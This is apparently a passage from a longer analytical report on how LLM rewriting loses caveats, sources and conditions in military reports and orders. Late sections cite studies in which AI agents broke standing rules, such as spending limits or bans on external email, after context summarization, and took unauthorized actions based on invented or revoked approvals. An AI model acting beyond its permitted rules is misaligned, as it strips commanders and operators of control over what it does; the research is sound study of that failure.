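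Nobody seems to have rerun WARBENCH on the models released since, including several that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested. WARBENCH also scores decisions, not summaries. A model might relay two conflicting reports faithfully and then choose badly between them, or choose well without mentioning the conflict. A headquarters that uses an LLM to brief a human commander is mainly worried about unmentioned conflicts, which WARBENCH doesn't measure.

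### Three reports, one farmer

Agreement between reports can mislead as badly as conflict. Suppose the farmer at the ford talks to a patrol, a policeman and an aid worker, and each passes the story on. The brigade receives "Local resident states tracked vehicles arrived overnight", "Police report armor at ford since last night" and "Aid agency aware of tanks arriving after dark", which look like reports from three sources although all of them come from the farmer.

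Say that the intelligence officer had put the chance of an overnight move at 25 percent, which is odds of 1 to 3. Say also that a report like this is three times as likely to come in if the move happened as if it didn't. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by three, so after *k* of them

$$\text{new odds} = \frac{1}{3} \times 3^{k}$$

| Independent reports | Odds | Probability | Official US term |
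|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 3 | 25% | unlikely |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% | roughly even chance |
| 2 | 3 to 1 | 75% | likely |
| 3 | 9 to 1 | 90% | very likely |

The brigade's only source is one farmer, so the right estimate is 50 percent. If a model counts the farmer's account as three separate confirmations, it will conclude "very likely" even though it has quoted everyone accurately.

Some models treat copies of a single report as independent confirmation. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four LLMs on 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models had no prior knowledge to rely on. The small model phi4 accepted 21 percent of the claims as true when it saw one news report for each, and 90 percent when it saw three identical copies from different outlets. Llama 3.2 went from 6 to 71 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 64 to 76 percent,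 a rise that could have been chance, and it accepted none of the claims when a note stated that all the copies came from one wire story.

But Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim when the three reports used different wording. Adding a note that the reports were rewrites of a single story cut acceptance to 36 percent. This is a problem for a chain of command because every hop rewords the text and so removes the most obvious sign of copying. The duplicate-finding software that Metales and colleagues used linked 92 percent of lightly edited copies to their originals, but none of the copies that an LLM had rewritten.

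A model may also recognize that two reports share a source and still count them as independent. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, asked GPT-5.5 which of two new papers came from a different clinical trial than the evidence it already had, and it answered correctly every time. When they asked it in separate sessions to weigh the evidence, it marked a second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in 15 out of 15 attempts. It did not make this error with exact repeats. The 15 attempts cover only three medical questions, too few to establish how common the error is. In two further cases, labeling each paper with its trial and telling the model to combine evidence by trial removed the error for GPT-5.5, but two small open models still made it.

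Training is another possible remedy. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that prompts warning about repetition didn't make models consistent. Fine-tuning one small model and adding a prompt about credibility cut its repetition bias by 78 percent when government and social media sources conflicted.

Counting each source only once would be too crude, because sources can partially overlap. If three officers question the farmer separately and hear the same story, they have ruled out a mistranslation but not a mistake by the farmer, so their reports together are worth more than one report but less than three. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the value of three agreeing reports from one source in an artificial case where each report is right 65 percent of the time. The three are worth 3 independent reports if their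 errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the errors correlate at 0.3, 1.3 at 0.6, and 1 if the reports are copies.

Shao and colleagues then gave models nearly 3,000 such puzzles, with the correlation stated in the prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost exactly right. The cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three pure copies as worth about 2.9 reports. Telling the models to use only the first report from each source made Haiku more accurate on pure copies. It made Opus and Sol less accurate when the errors were unrelated, because they had to discard good evidence.

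So the best current models can do this arithmetic if someone tells them which reports share a source and how closely. A brigade will rarely know how closely the reports are linked. It could know which ones share a source if provenance rules made every report name its original source, but in the chain that began at the ford, the farmer was no longer mentioned by the time the analyst's report was written.

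## What repeated rewriting does to a report

Once the analyst's report had left out the farmer, nobody further along the chain knew to mention that source. Details lost in one rewrite are missing from the later ones too, so several careful rewrites can together do serious damage to a report.

### How people pass a story on

In *Remembering* (1932), the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described a method called serial reproduction. One person reads a text and rewrites it from memory, the next person does the same with that version, and so on down a chain. One of Bartlett's texts was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American legend in which a young man joins a war party, decides that his companions are ghosts, and dies the next morning. By the end of one chain, it had become a short, tidy account of a fight and a death, with no ghosts. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) summarizes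 later researchers' findings that as people repeatedly retell stories, the stories become simpler and more alike, expressions of uncertainty fade, and claims lose their connection to their sources.

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when someone draws an inference from a body of evidence, then passes on the inference without the evidence. Staff officers probably lose more information this way than through poor memory, since they usually have the incoming text in front of them. The next reader gets a firm statement with little basis for judging it, and mostly has to trust whoever wrote it. In the ford case, the analyst absorbed the uncertainty by writing that the vehicles had "moved to the northern ford overnight". From then on, the brigade depended on the analyst's judgment of a farmer's reliability without knowing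 it.

A headquarters can't function unless writers leave some uncertainty out of reports, because a commander can't weigh every doubt about every observation. This does harm when readers can't tell how much uncertainty the writer left out. They then have to guess how strong the evidence is, according to *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology. In *Meta-Uncertainty and Its Implications for Military Communications*, Hammond models two scenarios in which a message arrives without its explanation and finds that having to guess can lead to worse decisions. Hammond suggests that recipients assign probabilities to the possible interpretations, which is sensible but seems like more work than sending the explanation.

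### How fast details disappear

If a detail survives each hop with probability *q*, and the hops are independent of one another, its chance of surviving *n* hops is

$$P(\text{survives } n \text{ hops}) = q^n$$

The table applies this to a report with twelve details that passes through five hops.

| Chance of surviving one hop | Chance of surviving five | Average number left of twelve | Chance that all twelve arrive |
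|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 9.3 | 5% |
| 90% | 59% | 7.1 | 0.2% |

An editor who keeps 95 percent of the details looks careful, but five such editors lose nearly a quarter of the report. (The last column also assumes that details disappear one at a time. In practice, cutting one sentence may remove three of them.)

The independence assumption fails mainly because some details survive much more easily than others. Suppose half the details in a report are place names, which have a 99 percent chance of surviving each hop, and half are hedges, which have a 50 percent chance. The first hop keeps 74.5 percent of the details overall. If every hop kept that share, 23 percent would remain after five. Instead, 49 percent would remain, because almost everything left after the first few hops is a place name. The formula therefore underestimates how much of the report survives, but the overall figure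 of 49 percent obscures the loss of hedges, only 3 percent of which remain.

Using the same model at every level also makes the hops less independent. Details that the model tends to keep will probably survive every rewrite, and no level uses a different model that might keep the details this one tends to cut.

### Why a later hop can't restore what is lost

Let *X* be the patrol's message, *Y* the battalion log, and *Z* a brigade summary whose writer sees only the log. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, states that

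$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

Here *I* is mutual information, the number of bits one text reveals about another. The formula means that no rewrite of the log can reveal more about the patrol's message than the log does.

For example, suppose patrols report "bridge-layer" and "possible bridge-layer" equally often. The choice between the two then carries one bit of information. If the battalion's clerk types "bridge-layer" in both cases, that bit is missing from the log. Even a skilled editor at brigade, working from the log, could only guess which reports had said "possible" and would be right half the time.

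The inequality holds only if *Z* depends on *X* through *Y* alone. It doesn't apply to an editor who radios the patrol, opens the original message or has a second report about the ford. It also limits only information, so a rewrite can make a muddled log much easier to understand without adding anything about what the patrol saw.

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) shows the same limit in a small experiment with LLMs. In each of eight cases, a planner had to find someone to serve each of four to eight appointments. Regular capacity was too small to cover them all, and the outside providers who could fill the gap were listed only in separate records. The planner saw short reports on those records and made the right decision in five cases. A reviewer that reread the same reports also got five right, while a reviewer that could open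 the records got all eight right after opening an average of 2.25 records. Ao and colleagues calculated that the planner had already made the best possible use of the reports, so thinking longer about them couldn't have helped. This calculation explains the result better than a larger sample would.

### How much language models lose

Ghafouri and Ferrara had Gemini 3.0 Flash relay an invented 195-word news story about a library renovation through 100 hops. At each hop, the model saw only the previous message and an instruction to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent. An average of 8.8 of the story's 26 tracked details survived across 100 such chains, and the text shrank to about 50 words. Nearly all the loss came in the first 20 hops, after which a third of the details remained. If every further 20 hops had also cut the details to a third, an average of about 0.1 details would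 have remained at the end.

The city's name survived in every chain. About half of the hedges and people's claims disappeared in the first rewrite. When Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the model to present the final text to a human reader, the number of details barely changed, as the data-processing inequality would suggest. In a separate test using a text with three viewpoints on data privacy, fewer than one viewpoint survived on average.

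In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) got a very different result by telling each model to pass on everything. Zeng generated short briefs on software, incidents and logistics, each containing twelve facts, and sent them through six hops. With a capable model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, a grader could still use the final version to answer at least 97 percent of questions about the facts. Requiring the model to also pick out the most time-critical item at each hop changed that share by less than two percentage points.

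Zeng also ran the chains with a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which is small enough to run on a cheap laptop. With this model, the message format mattered. The next table shows the share of facts whose exact wording survived.

| Message format | After one hop | After six hops |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, with an instruction to keep every fact and copy names and numbers exactly | 95% | 82% |
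| Free prose | 87% | 71% |
| A form with six fixed fields | 84% | 80% |
| Lines of subject, relation and object | 83% | 65% |
| A list of labels and values | 73% | 59% |

The form lost more facts than either kind of prose when the small model first filled it in, but it lost only four percentage points over the next five hops. If every hop had kept only 84 percent of the facts, about 36 percent would have survived. Military report forms may protect facts in the same way if they have a place to record them. Zeng's form had a place for all twelve facts, but the battalion log at the ford had no box for recording mist.

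The two experiments used different models, Gemini and DeepSeek, so they don't isolate the effect of the instruction. Still, the instruction probably explains most of the gap between losing two-thirds of the details and losing almost none. Most steps in a chain of command exist to shorten a report, so the heavier loss is probably the more relevant result for armed forces.

Small models distort texts over long chains of translation, even though translation is supposed to preserve everything. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models with seven or eight billion parameters translate 150 texts from each of three collections out of English and back 100 times. A larger model checked how many statements in each version the original supported. On news articles, support fell roughly five times as fast through Thai as through French. When each round went through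 both languages and the models took turns at random, the original supported only 6 percent of statements after ten rounds, or 30 translations.

In the original text of one Thai chain, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell on a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus had received a $50,000 fine. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after hitting a rock. The number stayed the same through 100 rounds while its meaning changed twice, so a program that checked only whether figures matched would have missed the worst errors.

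Stricter prompts and a near-zero temperature both helped in further tests on 30 news articles. With these changes, accuracy slipped during the first two rounds of translation through French, then stabilized. A coalition headquarters will not translate a report 30 times, and current models are much better at Thai. But a villager's account may be translated from a local language into French and then English before anyone summarizes it, and a staff that counts only its summaries will miss those translations.

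### Where the wording drifts

Repeated rewriting also pulls texts toward a model's usual style. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, provided an early demonstration with six models that are now old. They ran chains of 50 steps from 20 starting texts, measured properties such as length and toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), and fitted a line to the results:

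$$\text{final value} = a + s \times \text{initial value}$$

If *s* is between 0 and 1, further runs of the chain bring texts closer to the value *a*/(1 − *s*), which Perez and colleagues call an attractor. The attractor's strength is 1 − *s*. At a strength of 1, every text ends at the same value, regardless of its starting value.

Toxicity quickly fell almost to zero. The pull was stronger when the models had more freedom. It was weakest when they only had to rephrase a text and strongest when they had to continue it. When the models had to write a new text inspired by another, Mistral 7B's first versions were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic. A headquarters that will use a model at several levels should therefore test it over several steps, because testing only one can mislead.

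For reports, the more worrying attractor is a moderate tone of certainty. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolute, which scored from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. After 100 hops, their average scores were all within 0.6 of each other, at around 4.4, an attractor strength of roughly 0.9. The tentative versions had become firmer and the absolute ones softer, which may partly explain why studies of single rewrites found changes in both directions. In a long enough chain, a solid report and a rumor would end up sounding about equally reliable.

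The last hop can change the tone even when the earlier ones preserve it. Ghafouri and Ferrara started some chains with an anxious post about a new job, and after 100 hops 96 percent of the texts still read as mainly anxious. After one request to share the message with a human reader, only 27 percent did, and more than half read as hopeful. This result may not apply to warnings about an attack, but the staff should still compare the commander's version with the one the analysts used.

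### Whether a later model corrects an error

Zeng also tested what happens to a false statement. A program replaced the name of the person in charge with a wrong one at the third hop. The wrong name was still in the message at the sixth hop in 83 to 100 percent of chains, depending on the format. The right name survived about as often in matching chains without the swap. The swap did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts.

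This test used only the small Qwen model, but a better model could not have recovered the right name either, because nothing else in the message pointed to it. Zeng didn't test errors that a careful reader could detect. If a log reads "Four tracked vehicles: two tanks and one bridge-layer", a capable model might detect that the numbers don't add up. It could copy the line, flag it, or change "four" to "three". But if the clerk had left out a tank, changing the total would remove the only sign of the mistake. Flagging the line is safest, and it gives someone a reason to check with the patrol.

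### Whether AI could shorten the chain

AI might also reduce distortion by removing human hops. An LLM could read all sixty reports and brief the brigade commander directly, with no battalion log or analyst's report in between. Five human hops that each keep 95 percent of the details would pass on about 77 percent, and five that each keep 90 percent would pass on about 59. An LLM would have to keep more than that to improve on them. The models that summarized hospital notes kept between 50 and 68 percent of the findings, which is less than the more careful staff would pass on and roughly the same as the other. But even 90 percent per hop may be too high for people who have to turn sixty reports into a page. Nobody appears to have measured how much real staffs keep, so both human rates are guesses.

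The data-processing inequality favors a single reader, because a team can't extract more from the reports than they contain. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that one LLM did better than a team when both could do the same amount of reasoning. But they add that if a model makes poor use of a very long text, a well-designed team that divides up the reading may recover more of what matters. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) similarly found that LLMs can have trouble using a message even when it is complete. So having one model read sixty short patrol reports is a reasonable way to shorten the chain, but this may not work for a theater's entire traffic.

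Removing a level is safest if the people there only recopy or reformat. Zeng's results suggest that a capable model told to pass everything on could replace them with little loss, although forwarding the original message would lose nothing. Other levels evaluate data for reliability, relevance and importance, which turns it into what the U.S. Marine Corps calls "knowledge." For example, a battalion intelligence officer may know that the farmer has reported tanks twice before and was wrong both times. Adding this knowledge doesn't violate the inequality, because the officer has a source besides the patrol's message. If the brigade cuts this officer out, the commander will receive the farmer's story in full and may be more likely to believe it.

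AI can also make the chain longer. The official who rejects any product that hasn't been through AI adds a hop to each one, and the analyst in the ship case used a chatbot twice. Suppose a report passes through five human hops, each of which keeps 95 percent of the details. About 77 percent of the details survive. If each writer also has an LLM polish the text, and each polish keeps 98 percent, about 70 percent survive.

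Giving everyone the original reports doesn't solve the problem either. Dubaz (2016), a US officer who served in Afghanistan in 2007 and 2008, recalls that nearly every echelon analyzed the same databases with its own slant or interest, which produced "a flawed sense of understanding". When echelons that used the same databases agree, their agreement can also be mistaken for independent confirmation, as the farmer's three reports could.

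Direct access is more useful when a summary shows the commander which originals to open. In another of Ao and colleagues' tests, some reports named an available provider and others only indicated whether a record was worth opening. The planner opened an average of 1.0 records per case with this mix and about 1.5 when all the reports were of one kind, and it got every case right either way. A brigade commander can't read sixty reports, but the decision to commit the reserve depends on one claim about bridging equipment, and the patrol leader's message about it takes ten seconds to read.

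## Orders passed down to subordinate units

When AI rewrites messages, it can distort orders going down the chain as well as reports going up. Errors in orders may be harder to catch, because a company is supposed to act on an order once it arrives, whereas a commander who reads a report may still ask questions before deciding.

### One order, badly shortened

A standard operation order has five parts, which *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) lists as situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and control. Somewhere in those parts, a subordinate has to find the task, its purpose, the timing, the boundaries within which the unit may move and fire, the conditions for taking particular steps, and anything the unit must not do. In an invented example, a brigade sends this to its 2nd Battalion:

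> Hold the east bridge until 0400 so that 3rd Battalion can withdraw across it. Destroy the bridge only after 3rd Battalion reports its last vehicle across. Do not fire north of the church, where one of our patrols is hiding.

The battalion's staff has an LLM shorten the order for the companies:

> Hold the east bridge. Demolition authorized. No firing north of the church.

| Brigade's order | Restated order | What a company might now do |
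|---|---|---|
| Hold "until 0400" | "Hold" | Stay and take losses after the bridge has stopped mattering |
| "so that 3rd Battalion can withdraw across it" | Nothing | Assume that the aim is to keep the enemy from crossing |
| Destroy it "only after 3rd Battalion reports its last vehicle across" | "Demolition authorized" | Destroy it whenever that seems sensible |
| "where one of our patrols is hiding" | Nothing | Treat the ban as a formality when something moves near the church |

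At 0230 enemy tanks approach, and the company commander destroys the bridge to stop them while half of 3rd Battalion is still on the far bank. The brigade had, in a sense, authorized demolition, so a staff officer checking the summarized order for invented facts might well approve it.

### Commander's intent and mission command

Western armies deliberately leave a lot out of orders. Under mission command, a superior sets the task and its purpose, and subordinates choose the method. The commander's intent is a short statement of what the operation is for and how things should stand when it ends, so that subordinates can act sensibly when the plan no longer fits the situation. According to a paper from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, leaders should focus orders on the purpose rather than the details of how to perform the tasks, which works only if every level thoroughly understands the intent.

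Short orders are normal. Small Wars Journal's *Empowering a Mission Command Climate* quotes an old maxim that higher authorities should give shorter and more general orders, and that the next command down should add the necessary precision. An LLM that shortens the order at each level instead removes precision where the subordinate command should be adding it.

The purpose also helps subordinates infer details missing from the order. A company commander who knows that 3rd Battalion needs the bridge will probably work out the missing condition, because the commander won't want to strand that battalion. Without the purpose, the commander has no basis for inferring the condition. Missing prohibitions are harder to recover, because a subordinate who is free to choose the method will reasonably assume that anything the order doesn't forbid is allowed.

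A small omission can matter more in an order than in a background report. If one report omits a caveat, an analyst may find it in another, but a company usually has only one order for a task and little time to question it. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of LLMs on Korean court rulings, describes a similar problem with summaries that reach the right conclusion but omit legally essential material. A reader who hasn't seen the ruling has little reason to suspect that anything is missing.

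### Scoring an instruction with one part missing

A method from air traffic control can measure such omissions. "Climb to flight level 350" and "climb to flight level 350 after RIVER" share most of their words, but a pilot who receives the first instead of the second may climb into another aircraft's path. For *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) had 40 controllers rate how serious it is to lose each kind of information, and turned the ratings into weights. In an altitude instruction, the call sign and the altitude each have a weight of 1, and a condition such as "after RIVER" has a weight of 0.5.

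If *m* is the share of the total weight that a model gets wrong or leaves out, their two scores for an instruction are

$$\text{linear score} = 1 - m, \qquad \text{geometric score} \approx 0.00001^{\,m}$$

Leaving out "after RIVER" makes *m* equal to 0.5 divided by 2.5, or 0.2. The linear score is still 0.8, but the geometric score falls to 0.1. The constant 0.00001 is fairly arbitrary, though Chang and colleagues report that changing it does not alter the main rankings of models. Across 200 outputs, the geometric score correlated more strongly with controllers' judgments of acceptability (0.68) than the linear score did (0.59).

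GPT-5.4 scored 0.74 on a conventional measure that treats all parts alike, but it recovered every required part for only 44 percent of the instructions. Four cheaper models, given both rules and worked examples, extracted 83 percent of critical values such as altitudes but only 54 percent of conditions. These counts require an exact match, so some conditions counted as missing were in the output with a word too many or too few.

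A military version would need its own weights. Controllers rated a condition half as important as an altitude, but at the bridge only the task itself matters more than the condition.

### Sending less down on purpose

*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) makes the most developed argument for letting AI shorten guidance. Matei and Reed want AI to "condense" raw field data into structured databases as the data moves up the chain of command, then "distill" it into brief guidance for the units below. Headquarters would see the whole battlefield, while a platoon would see only what it needs. They consider this unequal access an advantage, citing research that decisions improve with more information up to a point and then get worse.

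In one example, a battalion commander who would otherwise receive 40 updates about collapsed bridges gets a single AI-generated message saying that the main supply route is compromised and recommending an alternative within four hours. The single message is easier to use, and a company commander who receives a brigade's entire order may also miss a condition on page 41. Army and industry speakers have also argued that AI could move intelligence faster up and down the chain, according to Myers (2026), in *The Army wants its units to use more data*.

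A company needs every restriction that applies to it, even though it can do without most of what the brigade knows about the enemy. Software that keeps only what seems relevant to the company could easily cut the clause about 3rd Battalion, because it appears to concern another unit.

Matei and Reed's proposed measures wouldn't detect the loss. They would track how much data arrives, how fast software structures it, how quickly a decision follows, and how much commanders trust the output, partly by counting how often they adopt its recommendations. A company commander who promptly acted on "Demolition authorized" would improve the measures of decision speed and trust. Their framework keeps people in charge of decisions and warns about excessive trust in AI, but it needs a fifth measure, the share of conditions and prohibitions in the higher order that reach the units they bind. It would also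 help to summarize the description of the situation but copy the restrictions word for word.

### An exercise with AI-drafted orders

The best public account of LLMs drafting real staff orders is an article for West Point's Modern War Institute by Captains Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, who served on the staff of the 3rd Brigade of the US 101st Airborne Division. The brigade used LLMs for this at a training center in Louisiana in April 2026. The lead planner stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes while software transcribed the talk. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of a brigade order in the correct format. Another tool extracted tasks, constraints (things the unit must do) and restraints (things it must not do) from the division's order.

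The brigade's staff produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each and still left two-thirds of the planning time to subordinate units. In Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), the brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said that battalions had their orders and defenses ready 72 hours early and used the time to rehearse. Rehearsals can reveal misunderstood orders, so units could use some of the time AI saves to catch its errors.

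The captains found wrong unit designations, travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes, and inverted phase lines (map lines that units use to coordinate movement). Some drafts also included boundaries or other control measures that had plausible names but weren't in the original order. Section chiefs caught these errors, but the article doesn't give the number of errors or clean drafts. All of these errors are wrong statements that an attentive officer can spot in the text. The captains don't list any dropped conditions, which could mean that the tools kept them all or that nobody noticed they were missing.

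The trouble with phase lines is consistent with an earlier experiment. In *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios*, Hans, Ustun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write the movement section of an order. LLMs confused directions and misread layouts when the terrain was described only in words, so the researchers gave GPT-4o simplified map images instead. Bell's brigade did not let AI design the plan itself for a similar reason.

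There is one measurement of how well LLMs read orders. In the mission-analysis test described earlier, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that models passed 72 percent of the items on constraints and restraints and 66 percent of those on the higher command's mission and intent. These were the models' best categories, but missing more than a quarter of the expected points about its own limits is a serious problem for a staff. One scenario contains an order to prepare plans for regime change, which only the national leadership can set in motion. A model fails if it merges those plans into the current operation, which is the same kind of error as the bridge error but on a much larger scale.

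### Rules that vanish and permissions that appear

No public study appears to count how often an LLM drops a prohibition when it shortens a military order. The closest evidence comes from AI agents, which summarize their own work when it gets too long and continue from the summary. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a standing rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked for something that would break it. The models never broke the rule while it was in view, but they broke it 30 percent of the time after one round of summarizing.

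GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60 percent of runs when the summary omitted the rule and in none when Chen restored it by hand. The choice of summarizer mattered more than the choice of agent, since even a good subordinate can't obey a rule it never receives. GLM-5.1 broke rules 7 percent of the time working from its own summaries and 53 percent working from DeepSeek's.

The models mostly kept refusing things that their training discourages anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number, but they stopped following local rules, such as a $100 spending limit. An order like "Do not fire north of the church" is also a local rule, because nothing in a model's training would suggest it. Chen's summaries were deliberately short, and when the limit was cut from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88 to 23 percent. Copying the rule back in after every summary eliminated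 violations in the main test.

Summaries can also add permissions. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) had small open models write handoff notes during office and coding tasks. False approvals appeared in 0.1 percent of one model's notes and 1.3 percent of another's. Of 42 false approvals that Chu traced, 18 followed an approval that someone had since withdrawn, and 21 followed a remark by a person with no authority to approve anything. A brigade may likewise permit something at noon and cancel it at one, and a summary of its orders could still report the permission as current.

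These errors were rare but could lead to unauthorized actions. Replacing the false approvals with neutral text cut unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. Chu pooled those results only after seeing them, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs.

Models also have trouble with the word "not". Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Models that had answered the normal question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one 37 to 71 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40 percent of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52 percent. Models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it. These are odd questions, and copying "do not fire" into a shorter order is surely easier than answering them. The result is more worrying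 when a model has to rephrase a prohibition or answer a question about it.

### Orders over the radio

If software transcribes a spoken order, it can lose a word before any LLM sees the text. Researchers usually report the word error rate:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{\text{words substituted} + \text{words deleted} + \text{words inserted}}{\text{words actually spoken}}$$

If a transcript of the order "Do not fire north of the church before two" omits "not", it reverses the order. Changing "the church" to "a church" is a much less serious mistake, but each gets one of the nine words wrong, an error rate of 11 percent. A low average word error rate is therefore weak evidence that a transcript is safe to act on.

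Speech recognition makes frequent errors on radio traffic. *Utilizing Multimodal Data for Edge Case Robust Call-sign Recognition and Understanding* (2024) reports a mean error rate of 26.8 percent for a leading system on live air traffic recordings, and nearly a quarter of the transcripts had error rates of 40 percent or more. Police radio is even harder to transcribe, according to *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (2024). *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested the kind of two-way radio that emergency services use and found that people outperformed every speech-recognition setup, especially when the link lost long bursts of data.

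Newer systems may do better, but no public study seems to have measured speech recognition errors on military tactical radio. The Louisiana brigade's success doesn't show how well speech recognition works over radio, because its planner spoke into a headset at a map. Coalition orders may also need translating, and the translation chains described earlier showed that a number can stay the same while its meaning changes.

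### Readback, backbrief and who writes the reply

Armed forces used readbacks to catch distorted orders long before they had LLMs. The receiver repeats the order to the sender, which catches a misheard time or a lost "not" if the sender is listening. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, point out that readback in aviation depends entirely on human attention and memory, which suffer when traffic is heavy.

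A recipient can read back an instruction correctly and still misunderstand it. According to Deng and colleagues, before the 2024 runway collision at Tokyo's Haneda airport, a crew mistook its place in the departure queue for permission to enter the runway. The published transcript shows that the crew had repeated the instruction correctly.

In a backbrief, subordinates explain to their commander how they intend to carry out the mission. At the bridge, if the company read back "Hold the east bridge, demolition authorized," the battalion would confirm it, because it matches what the battalion sent. But if the company commander explained, "When tanks appear, I'll blow the bridge," a battalion commander who had read the brigade's order would object, while one who had read only the LLM's version might not. Someone at the backbrief therefore needs to know the original order.

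Both checks assume that the reply shows what a person has understood. If a model writes the readback, a match shows only that the text arrived. If a model also checks the readback, it may miss omitted conditions. When Chang and colleagues had models judge pilots' readbacks, the models were consistently worse at catching a missing condition than a wrong number or call sign.

A model-written backbrief could be worse than none. Given the order "Hold the east bridge" and a map, a capable model might correctly guess that friendly troops need to cross and write a sensible plan around that guess. The battalion commander would hear the right answer and be reassured, even though the company commander had skimmed the draft and still planned to blow up the bridge. Whether this happens in practice is untested, but it is easy to guard against. The officer who will carry out the order should give the backbrief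 aloud, without a prepared text.

A model can still help by writing the questions. The Louisiana brigade's executive officer used an AI tool to write awkward questions for a staff meeting, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. For the company at the bridge, a good question would be, "What will you do if tanks arrive while 3rd Battalion is still crossing?"

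## Why readers accept a faulty summary

A commander can question a subordinate face to face at a backbrief, but the reader of a finished summary has to decide alone whether to doubt it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. It explains only some of the cases in which readers accept a faulty summary, since trusting a good tool is sensible when time is short. Some soldiers also trust AI less than they should.

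### Acting on an error and overlooking a gap

Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong output (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system raised no alarm (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which people reject an output that is better than their own judgment.

In a hypothetical example, a patrol reports a wire in a culvert on the road to a depot. A duty officer reads an LLM's summary of the night's reports before sending out a convoy.

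| Text of the summary | What the officer does | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| "Depot road clear" | Sends the convoy, despite having a photograph of the wire | Commission |
| Nothing about the road | Sends the convoy without opening the patrol's report | Omission |
| "Wire seen in culvert on depot road" | Dismisses this as another AI mistake and sends the convoy | Algorithm aversion |

Omission errors probably matter more than commission errors with summaries, since models often leave things out without writing anything false. Experiments mostly test commission errors, because it is easy to give people a wrong answer and see whether they follow it. Omissions may also attract less scrutiny afterwards. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people blame others less for harmful inaction than for harmful action.

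### When trust is justified

If an LLM's summaries mislead a commander 2 percent of the time and a rushed officer's notes do so 10 percent of the time, the commander should use the LLM, even though this will sometimes mean acting on a false summary. Those mistakes would result from a good policy rather than from automation bias. Some military tools may already deserve this kind of trust. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the best of several AI tools in an Air Force trial drew up tactical plans faster than military professionals and with fewer errors, though a staff would still need to know in advance which tool was the best.

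The commander also needs evidence for the 2 percent error rate. If an officer checks 50 summaries against their sources and finds no serious error, the true rate could still be about 6 percent, because a tool with that rate would produce 50 summaries without a serious error about one time in twenty ($0.94^{50} \approx 0.05$). An officer who has read 500 summaries without opening a source has much weaker evidence, since they would have missed most omissions.

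A good record can make readers careless. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better models can still be worth having. If serious errors fall from 10 to 2 percent of summaries, and readers who used to catch half of them now catch only a tenth, the share of summaries with an uncaught error falls from 5 to 1.8 percent. The risk is greatest when the material changes, for instance when a new unit arrives with its own abbreviations, because the model may then do worse than its record and readers have stopped checking.

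### Workload, fluent prose and familiar formats

An officer with 20 minutes for 60 reports has 20 seconds to check each one. One respondent quoted in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) complained that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI". Another looks things up only if something "seems off". This saves time, but a reader who does it is likely to miss most of an LLM's errors because they usually don't look odd.

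Nicholas Clark, a retired colonel and former special operations intelligence officer who now teaches mathematics, describes an example in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2025), published at West Point. "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" is a pangram, a sentence that contains every letter of the alphabet. When Clark typed "cat" instead of "dog", Google's AI tool still called the sentence a pangram, although it no longer has a *d* or a *g*. Few people would check the letters, because the answer is fluent and almost matches something they already know.

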